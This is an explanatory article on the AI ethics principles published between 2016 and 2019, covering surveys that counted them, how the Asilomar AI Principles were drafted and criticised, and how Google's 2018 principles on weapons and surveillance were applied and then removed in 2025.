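# The AI Ethics Principles of 2016–2019 and How the AI Safety Community Judged Them

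## What were the AI ethics principles of 2016–2019, and who wrote them?

AI ethics principles are short public statements of values or goals that AI development should respect, usually without any means of enforcement. Typical principles are that AI systems should treat people fairly, that outsiders should be able to find out how the systems work, and that someone should take responsibility when they do harm. Between 2016 and 2019, companies, governments, professional bodies and campaign groups published dozens of these lists. The best known are the Asilomar AI Principles (2017), named after a conference centre in California; Google's AI principles and the OpenAI Charter (both 2018); and the 2019 AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy democracies.

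Part of the push for principles came from the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the death of a large share of humanity or the permanent ruin of its prospects. Several of its institutions sent people to Asilomar. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2017) reported that all three of its founders gave talks or sat on panels there, and that colleagues from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also attended.

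Many early AI governance researchers were also longtermists, meaning they considered positively influencing the long-run future a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that far more people may live in future centuries than live now, so a disaster that cut the future short would be worse than almost any other, and even a small reduction in its probability would be worth a lot. A person can fear an AI catastrophe without accepting longtermism, since a disaster in the next few decades would kill people who are already alive.

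### A principle, a standard and a law

Principles are one governance lever, a way for people inside or outside a laboratory to try to change how it develops AI. Other levers include standards, audits and laws.

*The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) summarizes the seventh Asilomar principle as a call for transparency about the reasons when AI causes harm. A developer who sincerely endorses this principle must still decide what the system should record, how long to keep the records, who may see them, and what would count as an explanation.

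A standard settles details of that kind in a technical specification exact enough for an engineer to build to and a tester to check. In Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), the roboticist Alan Winfield pointed out that the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, launched its AI ethics initiative through the same arm that developed the Wi-Fi standard, which lets phones and routers from rival firms connect. A standard for the seventh Asilomar principle would list the events a system must log, specify the log's format, and include a test of whether a log is adequate. The IEEE initiative produced its ethics recommendations separately from its proposals for standards projects.

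Courts and regulators can enforce a law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with transparency obligations for some AI systems and heavier duties for those it classes as high-risk. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) explains that an EU regulation binds private companies as well as governments, and that individuals can rely on it in ordinary courts. The OECD's text is a non-binding recommendation to governments, and those that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best.

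Lawyers call this soft law, meaning rules or commitments that people are expected to follow but courts cannot enforce. The term fits intergovernmental texts most naturally, but Ienca and Vayena (2020), in a mapping study for the Council of Europe, also used it for the principles of private companies and research institutions.

### The wave in order of date

The table lists the main events. The word counts come from *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), which compares 21 prominent texts.

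| Date | Event | Who was behind it | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 September 2016 | Launch of the Partnership on AI, with a list of tenets | Amazon, Facebook, Google and DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft | 1,481 |
| December 2016 | *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 1 | IEEE | 40,915 |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute and conference participants | 646 |
| December 2017 | *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 2 | IEEE | – |
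| 9 April 2018 | OpenAI Charter | OpenAI | 441 |
| 7 June 2018 | Google's AI principles | Google | 882 |
| March 2019 | *Ethically Aligned Design*, first edition | IEEE | 108,092 |
| April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | Expert group that the European Commission appointed | 16,546 |
| 22 May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | OECD governments | 3,249 |
| 28 May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 766 |
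| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles, drawn from the OECD's | G20 governments | – |

The groups behind these texts overlapped. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) described the partnership as a non-profit forum where rival companies would discuss the ethics of AI and formulate best practices. Mustafa Suleyman co-chaired it for DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, welcomed the partnership the next day. The institute's article, *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016), noted that IBM's Francesca Rossi, one of the partnership's leaders, sat on the institute's scientific advisory board. The institute held the Asilomar conference in early January 2017, a little over three months later. *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute,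 2017) presented the Asilomar principles as a further step after a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which had produced open letters on beneficial AI and on autonomous weapons.

More than a hundred experts contributed to version 1 of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, and the editors invited the public to comment by 6 March 2017. Even the 2019 edition opened with a disclaimer that its views were the authors' own and did not necessarily reflect the IEEE's official policy.

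The Beijing AI Principles were the first declaration of AI principles from China's public sector, according to the technology news site TechNode, with endorsements from Peking and Tsinghua universities and from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The Ministry of Science and Technology backed the academy that issued the text, but the State Council, China's chief administrative authority, neither wrote nor endorsed it. TechNode quoted Chris Byrd, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, as saying that the world had enough AI principles and needed to get into the details.

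### What prompted it

The principles followed fast progress in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, years earlier than most experts had expected. Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* called public interest in AI that year unprecedented in the field's sixty-year history. GeekWire linked the Asilomar conference to worries about AI's rapid rise that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had voiced.

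Scandals over data and bias gave people more immediate reasons for concern. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, suggest three that may have fed the wave. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and reported that it wrongly labelled black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. In 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising, and an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The 2018 cases came too late to have started the wave, which already included the Partnership on AI, the IEEE drafts and Asilomar. They coincided with its peak, as 61 of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected appeared that year.

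Golpayegani and colleagues trace the growth in international AI policymaking since 2018 to public concern triggered by whistleblowing about practices in major AI companies. That year, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone footage, about two months before the company published its principles.

There was also very little law on AI. Rules on privacy and discrimination applied to AI systems as to other products, but no major jurisdiction had a general AI statute. Corrêa and colleagues cite a count of AI-related bills in legislative records that rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. Principles could fill this gap quickly, and Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, interpreted their spread as a governance response to the growth of AI research and the AI market. Hagendorff thought the industry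 texts served to persuade legislators that laws were unnecessary. The two readings are compatible, since a government expert group and a company facing regulation could want the same kind of document for different reasons.

### Counting the documents

By early 2018, new lists of AI principles were appearing faster than anyone could compare them. Jessica Fjeld of Harvard told the Berkman Klein Center (2020), the university's internet research centre, that she seemed to be "hearing about a new set of AI principles every other day". Several research teams began collecting and comparing the lists.

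The survey by Jobin and colleagues, three health ethicists at ETH Zurich, was for years the largest. They found 27 documents through four web pages that collected links to AI ethics principles. They then searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and checked up to 200 results for each, which added 28. References in those documents led to 17 more, and they found another 12 by continuing to look until 23 April 2019, for a total of 84. To qualify, a text had to be issued by an institution, refer to AI or a related notion in its title or description, take a moral position on what people should do, and be available in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

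Private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies issued 18. Academic and research institutions issued nine, intergovernmental bodies eight, and non-profits and professional associations seven each. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, while no African or South American country had a document of its own in the set. About 88% were published after 2016.

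One researcher tagged every relevant passage, and two researchers then sorted the tags that concerned ethics into eleven principles:

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms under this heading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, communication, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-bias, diversity, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, harm, precaution |
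| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Five appeared in more than half, which Jobin and colleagues described as a convergence. But the headings are broad, so more documents fit under them. "Non-maleficence", for example, covers both a promise to keep customer data secure and a warning about weapons.

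Jobin and colleagues found that documents naming the same principles disagreed about what a principle meant, why it mattered, which issues and actors it applied to, and how to put it into practice. Transparency, the most common principle, drew disagreement on all four points. Some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, others the limits of a system, and others their investments in AI. Some valued transparency as a way to prevent harm, others as a way to win trust. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits, while companies tended to prefer technical solutions. Issuers also disagreed about whether to hold developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry responsible, and whether an AI system could itself be accountable in a human-like way.

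The principles could also conflict. Removing bias from a system may require larger and more varied datasets, while respecting privacy gives people more power to withhold their data. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines did not make clear which principle should take priority.

Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, compared a smaller sample of 36 prominent documents and sorted 47 principles into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, privacy and accountability in 97%, transparency and explainability in 94%, safety and security in 81%, professional responsibility in 78%, and human control of technology and the promotion of human values in 69% each. Agreement looks stronger here than in the Zurich survey, probably partly because the sample was limited to prominent documents, which tend to borrow from one another.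 Documents still differed in what they meant by the same principle. Corrêa and colleagues highlight an example from Fjeld's team on privacy: a Chinese white paper of 2018 accepted that AI could gather more information about people than they had consented to give, whereas an Indian discussion paper called for a public informed enough for its consent to be real.

### What later counts changed

Larger collections confirmed the pattern and made the weak enforcement easier to see. By April 2020, a public inventory kept by the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch held more than 160 guidelines, only ten of which had practical enforcement mechanisms (Haas and Gießler, 2020, *In the realm of paper tigers*). Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, examined 100 documents and websites to see how the principles had been implemented. They counted 121 implementations,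 including 28 software tools, 26 further guidelines, 20 laws and regulations, and eight standards.

Corrêa and colleagues collected their 200 documents from 37 countries, and 129 of them dated from 2017 to 2019. They classed 98% as soft law. Companies and governments had each written about a quarter, much as in the smaller Zurich set. Although the sample was twice as large, it was little more geographically diverse. The United States supplied 58 documents and the whole of Africa one, though the team suspected that its languages and search methods had missed work elsewhere. The most common principles were also nearly the same, except that reliability, safety and security now ranked among the top five, appearing in 78% of documents.

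The surveys are a poor guide to how many texts dealt with catastrophic risk, which is the obvious thing for the AI safety community to count. Corrêa and colleagues put only about 2% of documents in a "long-termism" class, by which they meant a focus on problems from future AI systems, not the moral view of the same name. But they put 52% in a mixed class, where a text could qualify by discussing job losses or the environment. Hagendorff wrote, incorrectly, that none of his 21 guidelines discussed existential threats or the danger of a malevolent artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that matches or exceeds people across most tasks). His sample included the OpenAI Charter, which is about artificial general intelligence from its first lines; the Asilomar principles, one of which asks for planning against catastrophic and existential risks; and the Beijing principles, whose authors,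 as TechNode noted, acknowledged the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

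## How were the Asilomar AI Principles written, and what were they meant to do?

The Future of Life Institute, which is part of the AI safety community, ran the Asilomar conference. It published an account of how it arrived at the 23 principles, from the organisers' first list to the final vote.

The main conference lasted two and a half days in January 2017. Its sponsors included Elon Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety research (Conn, 2017). *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists 157 attendees but leaves out a few speakers, such as DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, so about 160 people took part. They were mostly AI researchers and technology executives, with some economists, lawyers and philosophers, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

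### From a long list to 23 principles

The organisers wanted to find the AI community's "shared vision for AI, should it exist". According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and merged those that overlapped. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees, asking for improvements and additional principles, and revised the list heavily in response.

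At Asilomar the attendees split into small groups to discuss the new list. The groups added several principles, improved others, and in several cases proposed competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version. At least 90% of the participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher of technology at California Polytechnic State University, attended the conference and signed the principles. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he called them "something like a meta-analysis" of proposals from bodies such as Stanford, the IEEE and the White House. He valued this because he thought the field needed someone to consolidate those proposals more than it needed another new set.

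### What the 90% threshold did

If all 160 attendees answered the final survey, any 17 of them could block a version by withholding support, even if they objected for opposite reasons. For example, nine might have found a sentence alarmist and eight too weak.

Several groups were big enough to block a principle alone. Conn's list has well over 17 people from the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control. The large technology companies probably had enough people there too. A principle that dismissed catastrophic risk or required companies to open their laboratories to inspectors would therefore have had little chance of being adopted.

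A contested principle could survive only if its opponents could accept the wording. One way to achieve this was to qualify the duty, as in the sixth principle, which calls for AI systems that are safe, and verifiably so "where applicable and feasible". Another was to leave out who has to act. The eighteenth principle reads, in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." The institute's account includes neither the losing versions nor the percentages, so the claim that the vote caused this style is an inference from the voting arithmetic and the wording.

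The vote also measured support for each principle separately, so "90% support" does not mean that 90% of the attendees agreed with the whole list. If a different tenth of the attendees had rejected each of ten principles, all 23 would still have passed, but nobody would have supported every one. Real dissent must have overlapped more than that.

### What the principles would require if taken literally

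The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides its 23 principles into three groups. The first five concern the goal, funding and culture of research, its links to policymakers, and the avoidance of races between AI developers. The next thirteen, "Ethics and Values", cover many of the same topics as other lists of the period, including safety, transparency, privacy, shared benefits and human control. The last five, "Longer-term Issues", deal with AI far more capable than any that existed in 2017 and set the list apart from most others.

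Under the race-avoidance principle, which is in the research group, teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Rival laboratories would have to agree on a safety standard, show one another that they had met it, and accept delays that a less careful competitor would not. The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended the conference, summarised its discussion of the problem by writing that two teams equally close to superintelligence will probably both skip safety testing if the first to finish gains a huge advantage. A team that follows the principle when its rivals do not may lose the race, and the text gives teams no way to check on one another.

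Capability caution, the first of the longer-term principles, holds that because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". It concerns how people should reason, so a company could accept it without changing what it planned to build. A government that accepted it, however, could not plan on the premise that AI will never outperform people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took it as a reason to assume that AI will become "maximally capable", as cryptographers assume the worst about attackers. This goes further than the text, which rules out confident forecasts of either unlimited capability or a ceiling.

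The attendees agreed in the Importance principle that advanced AI might bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and that people should manage it with "commensurate care and resources". Taken literally, this would mean budgets and institutions on the scale of the change. How much care and resources the principle calls for therefore depends on how large a change the reader expects and how likely they think it is.

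The next principle, on risks, calls for efforts to reduce risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Lin asked Conn to imagine a worldwide catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. For someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive, all of whom it would kill, the expected loss is 80 lives, and a modest effort would be enough. A longtermist who also counts, say, ten million billion future people who would then never be born gets an expected loss of a hundred million lives. Both could honestly support the principle, but the longtermist would want to spend about a million times as much. Lin complained that such large numbers "break the formula every time".

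The principle on recursive self-improvement covers AI systems designed to copy themselves, or to improve their own design so that each version is better at producing the next, in a way that could lead to rapid growth. Such systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Only three of the 23 principles use the word "must". To comply, a developer would have to work out in advance which designs could set off rapid growth, and then apply controls that the text does not name. The principle would not apply to a system that acquired the ability to improve itself by accident, because it covers only those "designed to" do so.

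Under the last and most demanding principle, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization". Taken literally, that would forbid a company from building it mainly for its shareholders, or an army from building it for military advantage. Somebody would also have to decide which ideals count as widely shared. Alexander noted that most attendees were American or European and lacked comparable contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia.

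### Platitudes and a broken taboo

The organisers' stated hopes for the text were modest. In its January newsletter, the Future of Life Institute said it hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals", the first of which required only that people talk about the list.

Alexander described the conference in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, published on Slate Star Codex the following month. He considered most of the principles "generic platitudes", such as that the benefits of AI should go to everybody, and found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate them over lunch. A Harvard philosophy professor moderated Alexander's table and led it calmly to what seemed the right answers. Friends elsewhere told him that some people rolled their eyes and others became very emotional, and his girlfriend reported that other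 tables "did everything short of come to blows". Since platitudes rarely provoke such fights, the arguments may have been over versions that the vote later removed.

Alexander valued the conference for other reasons, calling it partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". In an especially well-received talk on the need to end the taboo around the field, the speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who had hidden his study of AI safety from his professor. The professor turned out to be studying it in secret too. The programme also helped weaken the taboo. Because it included sessions on jobs and law alongside those on superintelligence, researchers could attend without seeming to endorse the fringe topic. They then watched prestigious colleagues call for an end to the taboo and heard people talk about the grants they had won.

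The postdoc and the professor both already cared about the problem, but each stayed quiet because he did not know that the other did. A public event can fix this in a way that private persuasion cannot, because it can make a fact common knowledge, meaning that everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Alexander thought the conference had created common knowledge that everyone valued research on aligning AI's goals with human ones, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Strictly, nobody can know something false, so what he described might be better called a shared belief. Before Asilomar, researchers may have overestimated how many colleagues would disapprove of safety work, and afterwards they may have overestimated how many agreed with it.

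Alexander's account is good evidence for the mood in the room, because he was there and wrote while his memory was fresh. He was on the side of the people whose success he described, so his remark that the agreement might not be real is more credible because it weakened his own side's case. But the organisers had chosen who attended, and outsiders cannot check much of the detail because the conference discouraged participants from reporting who had said what.

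His account cannot show that the conference changed what researchers went on to do, because the taboo was already weakening. The institute had held its Puerto Rico conference and published its open letter on beneficial AI two years earlier, and it ran a workshop for its existing grantees before the main event at Asilomar. AlphaGo's victory in 2016 had also made rapid progress harder to ignore. Isolating Asilomar's effect would require comparing attendees with similar researchers who did not go, before and after January 2017. Even then, the principles might deserve little of the credit, since the talks, money and famous guests could have broken the taboo without them.

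### Signing with doubts, and refusing to sign

Not everyone who signed the principles fully agreed with them. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he had been "a little bit torn". He disliked the wording of many principles and the lack of any order of priority. He also said that many of them would apply equally well to biotechnology or pesticides, so applying them only to AI implied that AI was the greater worry. He signed because he thought the spirit of the list was right and that it was important to move forward.

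The Capability Caution principle bothered him most. As a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions, so he agreed with it, but he thought it suggested that superhuman general intelligence was an immediate danger. He considered this a distraction from closer and probably bigger problems, such as job losses and terrorists using AI. He also thought that a system's power to act mattered more than its intelligence. For example, an automated system lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo, which was much more intelligent, could not hurt anyone.

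Yampolskiy's argument for planning for the worst only partly answers Weld. Yampolskiy said that if the pessimists turn out to be wrong, the world will still be in great shape, but this overlooks Weld's point that other problems lose attention. Neither man offered evidence about whether concern for distant risks crowds out concern for near ones. The principles themselves do not look like a distraction, since only five of the 23 address longer-term issues. The conference gave all of Saturday to human-level AI and superintelligence, but it also gave Friday afternoon to automation and jobs, the first of Weld's worries.

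Weld also complained that the principle on autonomous weapons lacked any "operational form". He expected each side in an arms race to blame the other while making its own weapons more accurate. Similarly, any laboratory can support cooperation on safety and say that its competitors are the ones cutting corners.

Bill Hibbard, who had attended the 2015 conference but was not invited to Asilomar, refused to sign. He objected that the transparency principles covered only the reasons for harm and for judicial decisions. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and means of every advanced AI system, because otherwise the public could not see how these systems affected them. The privacy principle gives people control over the data they generate but does not let them learn what a system does with it, so a company could respect the principle while using the data to manipulate their opinions.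 Hibbard also found other principles ambiguous. People's values conflict, and "shared" prosperity could mean subsistence payments for the unemployed and enormous wealth for the owners of AI. Without transparency, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to resolve these ambiguities fairly.

Hibbard anticipated the reply that openness would help malicious developers. He answered that Volkswagen's emissions scandal had shown that respectable firms also hide misconduct in secret software. He thought malicious developers would struggle to get enough data, and that governments could detect them by their systems' heavy use of computing power and electricity and their need to interact with the world. This was optimistic, since a malicious group might steal a finished system and avoid needing the data and computing power to build one. But his objection is the most constructive, because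 the disclosure he wanted would let outsiders check whether developers were following the other principles. The list mentions transparency in one more place, as part of a culture to be built "among researchers and developers", but doesn't mention the public there.

Hibbard thought that he and like-minded colleagues could have argued for a strong transparency principle if the organisers had invited them. But the principle would also have needed the support of 90% of the attendees, many of whom worked for companies with trade secrets to protect.

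### The 1975 conference as a model

The institute's choice of venue recalled an earlier meeting there on the safety of genetic engineering. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford proposed inserting genes from a monkey virus into a virus that infects a common gut bacterium. Other scientists feared that such experiments might be dangerous, and in 1974 a committee under Berg called for a halt until researchers better understood the risks. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar with a few lawyers and journalists and recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms. A year later the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American biomedical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines for the work it funded.

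Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that the Asilomar model shuts out the public, because experts decide which risks count and everyone else waits for the result. They draw on the bioethicist Ben Hurlbut, who holds that citizens in a democracy should shape a technology according to their own idea of the public good, rather than leave it to those who profit from it. In 2000, many organisers of the original biology conference met again with philosophers, lawyers and officials, and agreed that the model no longer suited a field with polarised opinions and large commercial interests. Berg later warned that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late".

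By that test AI had missed its chance by 2017, when executives and researchers from Google, Facebook, Apple and IBM helped settle the text. The biologists also had a narrow technical problem that they understood and a funder that could impose the answer, whereas the AI conference covered everything from privacy to superintelligence and had no such funder. Lin doubted that there was a profession to address. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes him describing a field with "no cohesive identity". He told Conn that anyone who can write code may work on AI, whereas doctors and lawyers need training and a licence.

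Blue and Hogan also claim that the conference promoted longtermism while ignoring the harms that AI was already doing, but they overstate their case. They put attendance at more than 1,000, over six times the true figure. They name Meredith Whittaker among the critical scholars who were absent, but Conn lists her as an attendee, along with Kate Crawford, whose work Blue and Hogan cite as evidence of existing harms. The heads of the American Civil Liberties Union and of Human Rights Watch's arms division sat on a policy panel. But several critics they name, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, are not on Conn's list. Alexander, a sympathetic attendee, also agreed with them that the programme worked to make concern about superintelligence respectable, though he thought this was a success.

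Critics are right that the public had no part in the drafting. Members of the public could sign the list afterwards but could not amend it. Blue and Hogan quote the institute's defence that meetings of experts "can significantly improve common understanding". Expertise is a good reason to consult AI researchers about how systems fail, but a poorer reason to let them settle how the world should share the wealth from AI, which is the subject of the fifteenth principle.

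### What happened to the text

Most of the signatures came early. CSER counted more than 1,500 by 31 January 2017, and the institute reported over 3,800 by August 2018. A Californian resolution of June 2023 listed 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, a total of 5,720. The institute's page still showed the same total more than two years later.

California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced the measure, which had 73 sponsors according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018). It passed the Assembly in June and the Senate on 30 August with no votes against. As a resolution, it expressed the legislators' opinion and imposed no duties. Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called it historic, but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

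Legislators tried again five years later with an almost identical text. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) records that the Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to none on 14 August 2023, as part of a batch of uncontroversial measures. No organisation had registered support or opposition, and the resolution died in the Senate. The committee's analysts wrote that the principles were meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, though the text never mentions such profits. In the same session, the Assembly's appropriations committee stopped a bill that would have regulated automated decision tools, and its Senate counterpart stopped one that would have created a state office for AI. Those committees deal with cost, so the bills may have failed over money, but the resolution had an easier passage because it imposed no requirements.

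The principles came closer to a law in Vermont, where a legislative committee received a document on them while considering a bill on AI. Vermont General Assembly's *House Committee on Energy and Technology* shows that Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, submitted the document on 28 April 2021 with written testimony and comments on two bills. Plural Policy's *H 410* (2022) shows that the governor signed the bill in May 2022 as an act on the use and oversight of AI in state government. The committee also had evidence from other witnesses, and these records do not establish that the principles influenced the act.

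Six years after the conference, the Future of Life Institute used the principles as a standard that AI developers had failed to meet. Its open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the leading laboratories did. The letter repeats the principle on importance almost word for word, then adds, "Unfortunately, this level of planning and management is not happening". It also describes laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race", which the principle on race avoidance was supposed to prevent.

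The institute wrote the letter differently from the principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff wrote it after consulting a few experts, and the other signatories saw it only when they were asked to sign. The staff cited the biologists' halt to their experiments in the 1970s as a precedent. They conceded that not all the signatories fully agreed with them, and said they did not think full consensus was possible on all the difficult issues. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, more than five times as many as the principles, and its demand was specific enough that anyone could see whether the laboratories had met it.

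## Did company principles bind the companies that published them?

Unlike the Asilomar list, principles that a company publishes for itself make clear who has to act. But they constrain the company only if at least one clause is specific enough to break, someone can notice the breach, and the company would lose something by breaking or repealing the clause.

Google and OpenAI are the most useful cases because each made an unusually concrete promise in spring 2018 and later issued new principles that omitted it.

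### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

Google employees who signed the letter against Project Maven wanted the company to end the contract, and to publish and enforce a policy that it would never build "warfare technology". More than 4,000 people signed (Digital Trends, *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*, 2018), and dozens of employees resigned the month after the petition (Kelleher, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Google had told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, but journalists obtained internal emails projecting up to $250 million a year.

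Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the principles on 7 June 2018, about a week after the company announced that it would not renew its Maven contract. So the protest ended Google's part in Maven, and the principles were at most a promise about future work.

In Google's *AI Principles*, Pichai listed seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial, and four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy. These were technologies likely to cause "overall harm"; weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"; surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"; and technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

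Building a missile guidance system would clearly have broken Google's weapons clause, but Maven is a harder case. The software picked out objects in drone footage for human analysts, and Google maintained that this was a non-offensive use. Critics replied that the military would use the results to choose targets. The principles did not specify how many human decisions had to come between an image and a strike before the software no longer "directly" facilitated injury. The employees who wrote the letter protesting Maven therefore could not have been sure that the new policy would have stopped it.

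The other items left Google more room. The clause on "overall" harm let Google decide whether a technology's benefits outweighed its harms, and the surveillance clause applied only where there was an international norm to violate. News reports later shortened the list to a pledge against weapons and surveillance. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) described a refusal to build tools that could be used for either, which was more than Google had promised. On the day Google published the principles, Pichai said it would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

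A 2024 copy of Google's principles page also lists factors for judging technologies with several uses, including whether Google is providing general-purpose tools or developing custom solutions. A cloud service that any customer can rent would therefore raise less concern than software written for an army, even if the army used both for the same purpose.

### A review that outsiders could not see

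Few people outside Google could have noticed a breach because they did not know what the company was building or for whom. Google set up an internal review process in which a central team examined doubtful projects and passed the hardest to a council of senior executives. By December 2018 the company had completed more than 100 reviews. It also decided not to sell general-purpose facial recognition through its cloud business until it had worked through the policy questions, although Amazon and Microsoft were already selling it.

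In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. Google probably gave up less than the contract's value suggests, because it also said it lacked the government certifications for parts of the work, and most observers already expected Amazon to win. Google added that it would have bid for portions of the contract if the Pentagon had divided it among several suppliers. The Pentagon did that with JEDI's replacement, worth up to $9 billion, and in December 2022 Google became one of four suppliers while Google's list of barred applications was still in force.

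Google did not publish the reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether the second contract had better terms or the company had become less strict. An external body might have helped. On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who could advise but not veto. They were to meet four times that year, discuss hard cases such as facial recognition, and publish a summary.

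Google's council lasted nine days. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Some staff also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew, and on 4 April Google dissolved the council and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions. The episode is strong evidence that Google's staff could still put pressure on the company in 2019. But they used that power to oppose members of the council, and dissolving it left executives to judge their own compliance with the principles.

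### Military work and the repeal

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry. Google told critics that the work was not aimed at military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services. This defence relied on the weapons clause in its AI principles, so critics could check it against that clause. In May 2024 about 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter in which they argued that military contracts went against the principles and asked management to investigate whether armed forces were using Google's cloud. Signatories told *Time* that summer that they had received no meaningful response.

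Protest had also become riskier. In 2018 Google had conceded the Maven protesters' central demand, but in April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over Nimbus. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported, based on internal documents, that Google staff had worked to meet the Israeli military's requests for more access to AI tools after October 2023. Even that report did not prove that Google had breached its principles, because they were least clear about military use of general-purpose tools.

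Two weeks later, on 4 February 2025, Google removed the list. All four categories had still been on the page on 30 January (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*). In their place Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and international law and human rights. It is hard to imagine a project that would clearly break this promise, since Google decides what oversight is appropriate.

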